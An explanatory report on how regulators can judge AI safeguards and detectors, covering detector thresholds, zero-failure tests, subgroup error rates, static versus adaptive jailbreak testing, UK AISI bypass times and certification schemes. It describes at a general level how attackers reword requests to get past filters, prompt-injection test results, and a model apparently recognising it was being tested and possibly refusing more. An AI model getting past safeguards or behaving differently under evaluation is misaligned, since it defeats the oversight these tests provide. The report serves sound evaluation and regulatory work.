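The Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph programme from potentially more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations, but it raises the share of accusations that are correct only if spies are more common among the employees the department still tests.

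### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the polygraph committee, told IT World Canada that a threshold set too low makes truthful people look deceptive, while one set too high makes deceptive people look truthful. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a detector to a different point on the same curve, so getting a better curve requires a better detector.

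A regulator should therefore ask for the sensitivity at a stated false-positive rate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs after setting each to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Neither design could then look safer just by blocking more. Detectors of AI-written text can perform poorly when their false-positive rate is limited in this way. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), Jabarian and Imas audited four of them on 1,992 everyday passages. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still pick out AI text.

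After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter, diverted requests fell by 85%. The filter could have become more discerning or merely more lenient. The company says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be put to harmful use, but it gives no sensitivity figure for either version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier filter that flagged 0.38% of traffic, has a more informative comparison. Among filters equally resistant to attack, larger ones generally flagged fewer chemistry questions by mistake, so they were more discerning rather than more lenient.

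Choosing a detector's threshold is partly a political decision, because it determines who is harmed by the detector's mistakes. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic accepted that its new cybersecurity filter would flag more harmless coding requests. That decision hurt programmers, who had no say in it. When the government relies on a detector, it should at least choose the threshold openly.

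### Clean results from small tests

Companies sometimes report that a safeguard had no failures in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

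Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise think an operation safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, observing no events in 100 people still allows a rate of up to 3%, and observing none in 1,000 allows up to 0.3%.

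In the chatbot example, a filter that wrongly flagged none of 1,000 harmless test requests could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 wrong flags in 10 million requests. To support a claimed rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 harmless requests with no false flags. The rule also applies to missed attacks, so a filter that stops all 50 attacks in a test may still miss about 6% of attacks of that kind.

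The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. The rule also fails against attackers who learn from each attempt.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can distort later calculations. Suppose a regulator compares an old filter that failed 20 times in 1,000 trials with a new one that never failed in 100. Using the upper limit of 3% for the new filter in a risk model would make it look worse than the old one at 2%, although its likely failure rate is lower. Winkler and his colleagues recommend expressing what is already known as a probability distribution for the failure rate, then updating it with the test results by Bayes' rule.

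Even a starting assumption meant to express ignorance affects the estimated failure rate, because there are several standard ways to express ignorance. After 100 trials without a failure, one gives an expected failure rate of about 1% and another about 0.5%. Using real prior knowledge seems right in principle, but a vendor and a regulator will often disagree about what is known. The test report should therefore give the raw counts, so that each can calculate the rate from its own assumptions.

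### Groups hidden in the average

An error rate averaged over all users can be low because most of them are never at risk of the error. The filter that flagged 0.38% of live traffic was mostly screening users who were not asking about chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports false-positive rates on chemistry exam questions of 1.50% for an easier set and 26.05% for an expert-level set. A professional chemist would have found the filter much more obstructive than the average user did.

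Facial recognition is a well-documented example involving race and sex. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that UK police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. When a volunteer's picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. A minister who saw only that figure might have concluded that the software needed no further scrutiny.

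The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, where any match was a mistake. The software scores each match between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 1.5% for men and 3.8% for women, so the overall rate must lie between the two. The rates varied more by ethnicity, at 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The figure for white volunteers reflects at most one or two errors, so the exact ratio between groups is uncertain, but the laboratory found the difference statistically significant.

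Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but cut the share of correct matches to 91.9%. The misses were also uneven, as the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

The absence of false matches at 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the highest plausible rate at about 0.08%. But they came from only 401 people, and several photographs of one face are not independent trials. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so by the same rule up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to false matches at that setting. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so it contains far more strangers whom someone could resemble.

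The people at risk from a false match are those already in the database, who may turn up as candidates in an investigation of somebody else's crime. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match and seek other evidence before acting. This is the follow-up the polygraph committee wanted, and it surely prevents many mistakes, but not all of them. POST reports that software of this kind was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

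Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought different software. In the laboratory's test, that software found every match and made no false ones in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This suggests that the unequal error rates were a fault of the earlier product and can be avoided in face searches.

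Detectors of AI-written text vary even more from product to product. In the best-known finding, from 2023, detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers and almost none by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues note in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025) that the 2023 study used only 179 student essays. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English learners' essays, but the effect was statistically significant and sizeable in only four. Most were less likely to flag essays by poorer pupils.

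*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, almost all before ChatGPT was released. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. After professional editors polished the English, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study used the detectors' default settings, so some of the worst might perform better at a different threshold. A regulator can't judge whether one detector is fair to non-native writers from the results of another. The vendor has to show the error rates for its own version, at the threshold it proposes to use, with enough people in each group for the rates to be reliable.

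## Tests against attackers who adapt

How many harmful requests a filter stops depends partly on how attackers respond to it. People who want malware from a chatbot notice what it refuses and reword the request until something works or they give up, whereas students whose essays go through an AI detector mostly write as they would have anyway. Testers who leave out attackers' responses can accurately measure how a filter performs under conditions it will never face in use.

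### Why a random sample gives no guarantee

Suppose there are a million ways to word a request for malware, and a filter misses 20 of them. Testers who draw 1,000 wordings at random have a 98% chance of seeing no misses. If they see none, they can use the 3/*n* rule to report that the filter misses at most 0.3% of wordings, which is correct because the true figure is 0.002%. They would need about 150,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

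Attackers try a wording, look at the refusal and change whatever seems to have caused it. This may lead them to one of the 20 in an afternoon, much sooner than drawing at random would. They can then use that wording every time, and if they post it online, so can everyone else. The filter misses every request from people who use it, even though the filter hasn't changed and the testers' figure is still correct.

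Most lists of attacks contain attempts that people have already published, often against older models, so they are not even random samples. Developers can also train their safeguards on these attempts, which may be why the filter in Young's study did so much worse on new prompts than on public ones.

### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, testers try a list of attacks they chose in advance. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the safeguard and change their attacks in response to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

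The researchers picked the defences themselves and used different benchmarks for different ones, so the results can't rank the defences or show what share of all safeguards would fail. But the pattern is old. Leading conferences have published many defences for image classifiers, and other researchers have regularly broken them with variants of simple, known attacks. A regulator who receives a near-zero figure from a static test should assume it is almost no evidence of how the safeguard would perform against a determined attacker.

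Static tests are still worth running. They take few resources and testers can repeat them exactly, so they are a good way to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Comparing two models on a static list is riskier, because the list may be made up of attacks that worked against one of them. OpenAI's list came from attacker models told to get past its GPT models, and the company says it expected the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse for that reason. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity bypass tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and some of that gap may come from the same effect.

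Allowing many attempts also doesn't make a test adaptive. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The attacks came from contests held no later than April 2026, before OpenAI released Astra in September. Attackers who could watch Astra's responses and adjust would probably succeed more often than the 8.5% estimate.

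OpenAI's system card also describes a test that was adaptive in one sense, because attackers could read the model's answers and change tactics over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" in a stronger sense, because they designed or tuned their attacks to counter each particular defence. A regulator should ask which sense a company means. OpenAI also ran its bypass tests on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in use, so the tests measure only one layer of protection.

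Test results can also differ from behavior in real use when the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then refuse more than it otherwise would. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

### Who was attacking

Saying that a safeguard "withstood adaptive testing" means little unless the reader knows who attacked it. A useful report describes at least the attackers' skill, knowledge of the safeguard, access and budget.

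Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the safeguard's design, a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century. This assumption is cautious but reasonable for a product with millions of users, because a single leak would end the protection that secrecy gives all of them.

They distinguish three levels of access. Some attackers can see and compute with everything inside the model, some see its answers and the probabilities it assigned to them, and some see only the answers. Members of the public using a chatbot are normally in the last group. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal numbers, is in the first.

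Security researchers and regulators are likely to treat an attacker's budget differently. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard it was to break. They argue, rightly it seems, that a defence is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in 24 hours. But the same defence might still deter a scammer who expects to earn less than the cluster costs to rent. A regulator who wants to know how much misuse a safeguard will prevent needs to know how much it costs to break, and other industries have spent decades working out how to estimate such costs.

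### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories certify the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The laboratory's evaluators look for ways to break the product and then score what each attack demands of the attacker. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method has five factors:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
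| Time needed | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public information) | 11 (closely guarded design details) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) |

The evaluators add up the five scores. An attacker with "basic" potential could carry out an attack that totals 0 to 9. An attack that totals 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 requires "moderate", and 20 to 24 requires "high". An attack that totals 25 or more is beyond an attacker with "high" potential.

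The easiest attack that works determines the product's rating. If that attack scores 22, for example, the product resists attackers rated moderate but not those rated high. If it scores 9 or less, the product gets no resistance rating. Vendors can't improve the rating by showing that the product would survive many harder attacks.

Two features of this scheme would suit AI safeguards. Its results describe a class of attacker, which a regulator can compare with the attackers it is worried about. It also makes evaluators say what help they had, so that a break by a team with confidential design documents doesn't count the same as a break by an amateur without them. However, the scores are conventions, and there is no deep reason why six months should score about the same as two custom machines and a set of secret plans.

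### The worst kind of attack in ISO/IEC 30107-3

Face and fingerprint readers have to cope with people who hold up photographs or wear fake fingertips. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well they do it. Testers following it sort fakes into what the standard calls species, each made in one way from one kind of material, and report a separate error rate for each:

> error rate for a species = fakes of that species accepted as genuine / fakes of that species presented

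They also report how often the reader rejects genuine users. Their summary figure is the highest error rate among the species that an attacker of a given potential could produce, rather than the average across species.

Suppose testers present 300 printed photographs, 300 videos on a phone screen and 100 silicone masks to a face-recognition lock. It accepts none of the photographs, 3 of the videos and 40 of the masks. The pooled error rate is 6%, and it would fall if the testers presented more photographs. Under the standard, they would report 1% for attackers who can produce a photograph or a video and 40% for those who can get a mask made. A phone owner might be happy with that lock, but a border agency would not. The standard has no pass mark, so the buyer or a certification scheme has to choose one.

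*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that the success rate for bypassing one safeguard was 3%, 13% or 75%, depending on the attack. The average of about 30% doesn't describe any particular attacker. For anyone capable of the strongest attack, the relevant figure is 75%.

The idea of a species applies less well to AI safeguards. Making a new kind of mask takes materials and practice, so a list of known fakes stays useful for a while. Phrasing a request in a new way takes neither, and two bypasses that look alike to a tester may work for different reasons. A report organised by species can show that a safeguard resists the kinds of attack on the list, but testers also need to let some attackers invent kinds that are not on it.

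### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a process for AI safeguards in particular. It has five steps:

1. The developer turns its policies into requirements. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", together with the attackers the developer has in mind.
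2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop people who already have access from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others working over time.
3. The developer gathers evidence. This can include attacks by experts on the whole system or on single parts, automated attacks, and static tests on existing datasets. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
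4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because people will find new bypasses after release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. It shows its reasoning to outside parties and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The fourth step matters more for AI than for most certified products because AI safeguards can change within months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, and an evaluation can easily take months.

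The process has no scoring table or pass mark, so the fifth step leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The process also accepts static tests as evidence without setting how much weight they should get. Given what happened to the 12 defences, a regulator using the process should probably require adaptive tests to support any claim about skilled attackers, and use static tests to check everything else.

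### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute (UK AISI) measures its own attacks by how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal bypass that would get the models to answer requests about biological misuse. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a bypass that was already public. For the second, experts needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new one. The report puts the increase in time at about 40-fold.

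The testers found a universal bypass in every system they had examined up to then. These bypasses let them extract forbidden information with about the same accuracy as from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards could still have improved greatly, and a regulator who heard only "every system fails" or only "40 times harder" would be misled.

The 40-fold increase comes from comparing one successful search on each model, and luck plays a large part in how long a search takes. If testers have the same chance of finding a bypass in every hour they work, the time to the first success follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of still having nothing after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time. A single search that took 7 hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 275. If two models were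 equally hard to break, the second would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one of every 41 comparisons. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. These calculations also leave out the fact that testers learn as they go. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate, provided the report included the teams that ran out of time.

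Part of the difference also comes from a public bypass for the first model. Before the bypass was published, that model might also have taken hours to break. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. Seven hours of work by the 2025 team may therefore have been a harder test than seven hours by the 2024 team, in which case the ratio understates the improvement.

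Under Common Criteria, a public bypass applied in 10 minutes with an ordinary computer scores between 0 and 3, depending on the skill it takes. The 7-hour bypass also gets 0 for time, because any attack that takes up to a day does. It gets 6 for expertise and, if the testers used only public information and normal access, 0 for the other factors. Both models would then fall in the lowest class and earn no resistance rating, whereas makers of bank-card chips commonly have them certified against "high" attackers. If the institute's experts had relied on sensitive design information from the developer, the second attack would score 13, and the model would count as resisting basic attackers. Testers therefore have one more reason to publish what they knew. The comparison also suggests that AI regulators would need a finer scale at the bottom, since developers would otherwise get no credit for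 real progress, such as raising the time an attack takes from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

A single bypass time for a whole model would be misleading. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to bypass for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Bypass times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. UK AISI attributes most of this variation to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack contest, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. These results give little support to the argument that a company's new model must be safer because it is more capable.

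The hours also do not translate directly into risk. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Its testers measured whether the model complied, but did not always check that the answer was correct or that a beginner could use it. One bypass may not be enough for an attacker with a long project. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the company more chances to block requests or ban the account. Tests run from accounts that the company has agreed not to ban do not measure the protection that bans provide.

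### Vassilev's proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a peer-reviewed journal, had published the paper in May. Policymakers are likely to give a lot of weight to a claim of mathematical impossibility from a government standards body.

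In the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) starts with the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite because anyone can keep adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

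Suppose a checker could verify such a statement. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof for some *x*, and output that *x*. The program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large enough *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the proof the checker accepted, which shows that no program that short can output *x*. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements once *n* is large enough, even though infinitely many of them are true.

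This part is a version of a well-known argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The next step is the problem, where Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify a certain fact about the length of computer programs, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that fact. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks.

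A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the proof's conclusion. The argument about program lengths applies to this filter, since there are infinitely many blocked prompts and some true statements about them that no checker can verify, yet no prompt gets past it. A filter that lets through only ten fixed questions about the weather would be equally secure. Neither filter is of much use, but a proof about every finite set of safeguards has to cover them, and the conclusion is false for both.

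Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a finite list could label every one correctly. He correctly points out that nobody has the resources to test them all, but that limit on resources doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

The same paper contains a better argument for his conclusion. Vassilev gives the example of someone asking how people break the encryption that banks use. The request could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. If they all type the same words, a filter that checks only the words has to treat them alike, so it will either refuse the student or help the thief. More context would reduce the problem, but thieves can lie about who they are. A filter that is useful to the public will therefore sometimes be wrong, however good its designers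 are. Together with UK AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested, this shows that regulators can't sensibly demand perfection.

A regulator who required products to have "no known bypass" might do some harm. The products that passed would be those that nobody had attacked very hard, and developers would have a reason to stop looking for bypasses.

Safeguards could still be useful even if the theorem established everything that NIST says it does. It would show only that a bypass exists, not how many there are, how long they take to find or what an attacker gains from one. Vassilev agrees on this point, and notes that his proof gives attackers no recipe. NIST presents his work as a case for continuous effort, with teams that search for bypasses before attackers do, frequent updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal, in Vassilev's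 words, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

People already buy safes on this basis. The American rating TL-30 means that testers with power tools failed to get in during 30 minutes of work. Buyers don't treat the rating as a guarantee that the safe will never be opened. They compare the 30 minutes with how long a burglar is likely to have before the police arrive.

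The comparison with safes is imperfect because a burglar has to repeat the work for every safe, whereas the first person to find a bypass can give it to everyone else for free. Smart card evaluators account for this by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Repeating a chatbot bypass may take almost no effort until the developer blocks it, and the developer of an open-weight model can't block it at all. A regulator who asks how many hours the first bypass took should therefore also ask how many the developer usually needs to notice and block one.

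## How medicine grades evidence

Health agencies also have to combine good trials, poor trials, company studies and doctors' experience into one judgement. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, reports that over 100 organisations use it.

GRADE users assess all the studies on one outcome together and rate how confident a reader can be in the overall result. They may therefore rate the evidence that a drug relieves pain as strong and the evidence that it prevents deaths as weak, even if both come from the same trials.

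GRADE grew through many separate papers over 20 years, and its developers admit that the guidance became outdated and badly organised. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a seven-part series in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to fix this.

### A question, a comparison and a threshold

Reviewers start with a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For an AI filter, the population might be people trying to get malware from a chatbot, and the intervention might be a particular version of the filter. The comparison could be the same chatbot without the filter, and the outcome could be whether they obtain working malware. Claims about safeguards often leave out the comparison. A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests adds little if the model would have refused nearly all of them anyway.

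Reviewers also choose the outcomes at this stage, and the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires them to include undesirable ones. For a filter, reviewers would therefore rate the evidence on wrongly refused users as carefully as the evidence on attackers.

They also need to decide how large an effect would matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. In the combined trials, these drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true figure plausibly lies) of 6 to 52. If a panel thinks preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 is worthwhile, the whole interval is above that threshold. If it wants at least 10, the interval includes values below that, and the panel lowers its certainty. Without such a threshold, a regulator can rate only the evidence that a filter has some effect.

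### Where the rating starts

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty. Observational studies compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, schools that buy an AI detector may already have had stricter teachers, so a fall in cheating after they bought it would prove little about the detector.

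Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, make an exception for harms that hardly ever happen without the treatment, because counting them doesn't require a control group. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, which found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. They consider these estimates as good as those from a rigorous trial. Similarly, a filter's wrongful refusals can't happen without the filter, so a company's own records could provide strong evidence about them, provided that someone reliable judges which refusals were wrong. The same records would be much weaker evidence about how much misuse the filter prevented, because that depends on what people would have done without it.

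### Five reasons to lower it

Reviewers look first for risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers carried out a study. In a trial, these include letting staff foresee which group the next patient will join, letting patients or assessors know who got the treatment, and losing track of many participants. Reviewers rate each study's risk as low or high. If high-risk studies supply more than roughly 55% to 65% of the combined result's statistical weight, reviewers usually lower the certainty rating.

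Otherwise, they check whether the two kinds of study agree. Corticosteroids shortened pneumonia patients' hospital stays by 1.0 day in three trials with a low risk of bias, compared with 4.4 days in six trials with a high risk. The reviewers used only the three low-risk trials and did not lower their certainty. A regulator with one demanding test of a filter and ten easy ones should likewise be willing to drop the easy ones rather than average all eleven.

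The direction of a bias also matters. In some malaria trials, doctors knew which patients were getting an extra drug, so they were more likely to blame symptoms on it. Yet they reported no more side effects in those patients than in others. The bias could only have made the drug look worse, so the reviewers had no reason to trust the result less. The same reasoning applies when a filter withstands attackers who have its secret design documents.

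Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers to write down possible explanations before they see the results, ideally no more than three, and to predict the direction of each. In one review of patients with both HIV and tuberculosis, the reviewers predicted that starting HIV treatment early would be worse for those with very low immune cell counts. If anything, the results pointed the other way. Without the written prediction, the reviewers might have come up with a convincing explanation for the opposite pattern.

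Directness is how closely the studies match the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example relevant to AI regulation. In trials from 2020 and 2021, two antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to, and laboratory tests showed that they worked much less well against it. The quality of the original trials had not changed, but they were now very indirect evidence about the patients doctors were seeing. The WHO panel strongly recommended against the antibodies without waiting for new trials.

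How direct a study is also depends on who is asking. In a European trial of more than 84,000 people, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced bowel cancer risk by 18%. Many of those invited never went, and the researchers used the Norwegian data to estimate a 45% reduction for people who did. A health minister deciding whether to fund invitations needs the 18% figure, while the 45% estimate is more useful to a patient deciding whether to accept one.

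A poor comparison also makes evidence less direct. Seven of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control group whose treatment was already known to be inferior. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. A vendor who compares a new filter with an obsolete one does much the same.

The evidence in the pneumonia example is imprecise because the interval crosses the threshold. If an interval is wide enough to include both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers usually lower the rating by two levels.

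The last reason, publication bias, is the hardest to establish because reviewers can't see the missing studies. Guyatt and colleagues recommend suspecting it when all the available studies are small and industry funded most of them. For the antidepressant reboxetine, the published trials overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%. Reviewers record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and "undetected" doesn't mean that no studies are missing.

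### Raising the rating and reading the result

Observational evidence starts with a low grade, but reviewers can raise the grade of good evidence if the effect is too large for hidden differences between the groups to explain. They consider raising it one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts, which justifies raising the evidence one level.

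A second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment comes with more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The result is one of four levels. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw problems, defines them in the usual way:

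| Certainty | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect almost certainly lies close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may differ substantially |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

The certainty of evidence is separate from the strength of a recommendation. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The panel also considers what patients value, and sometimes cost, feasibility and fairness. A panel can be certain that a drug works and still recommend it only conditionally because the benefit barely outweighs the side effects. Weak evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation, though there are exceptions.

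According to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, governments can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but a weak one requires substantial debate among the people affected. A regulator who says that the evidence for a filter is poor has rated the evidence but has not yet given a reason for or against requiring the filter.

### Grading a test

Most of these rules concern treatments, while AI detectors are more like medical tests. Reviewers commonly check studies of tests with QUADAS-2, a tool that Whiting and colleagues published in 2011. It covers four areas, all of which apply to detectors:

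- Whom did the researchers test? A test looks better when they compare very ill people with perfectly healthy ones. Similarly, a trial of an AI-text detector on essays written entirely by pupils or entirely by ChatGPT leaves out the essays that a pupil drafted and a chatbot polished.
- How did they run the test? They should choose the threshold in advance, and whoever interprets the result should not know the right answer.
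- How did they establish the right answer? If the labels are wrong, the accuracy figures will be too.
- Did everyone get the same check, and does the analysis include them all? Researchers who investigate only positive results never learn what the test missed.

AI companies often can't meet the last condition once a filter is in use. If staff review only flagged conversations, they can calculate precision but not sensitivity. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if misses are fairly common. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the filter missed five harmful ones, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would almost certainly contain none of them.

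An accuracy study can start at high certainty under GRADE even though it isn't a randomised trial, because it compares each result with the truth and needs no second group of patients. But this certainty applies only to the test's accuracy. Schünemann and colleagues explained in the *BMJ* in 2008 that a test helps patients only if someone acts on the result and the action does some good. Reviewers therefore ask what happens to the people the test rightly flags, wrongly flags, rightly clears and wrongly clears. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of false alarms as anxiety, cost, repeated scans and biopsies of harmless lumps.

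### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

Accuracy is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because it is easier to observe than the outcome people care about and they expect the two to change together. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning against trusting surrogates.

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first confirmed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned the patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared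 with 26 of 743 on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they suppressed the extra beats.

GRADE users lower certainty by one or two levels for a surrogate, depending on how reliably it predicts the real outcome. In kidney disease, for example, blood calcium and phosphate are very indirect evidence about broken bones and might lower certainty by two levels, while bone density is less indirect and might lower it by one.

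The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks is also a surrogate for how much harm people do, which is what the public cares about. If blocked users switched to an open-weight model whose use nobody monitors, the company could report a better block rate even though misuse had stayed the same and become harder to detect.

### AI-supported breast screening

The best evidence for any AI detector probably comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, where an AI system sent each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore tested radiologists working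 with AI, not AI on its own.

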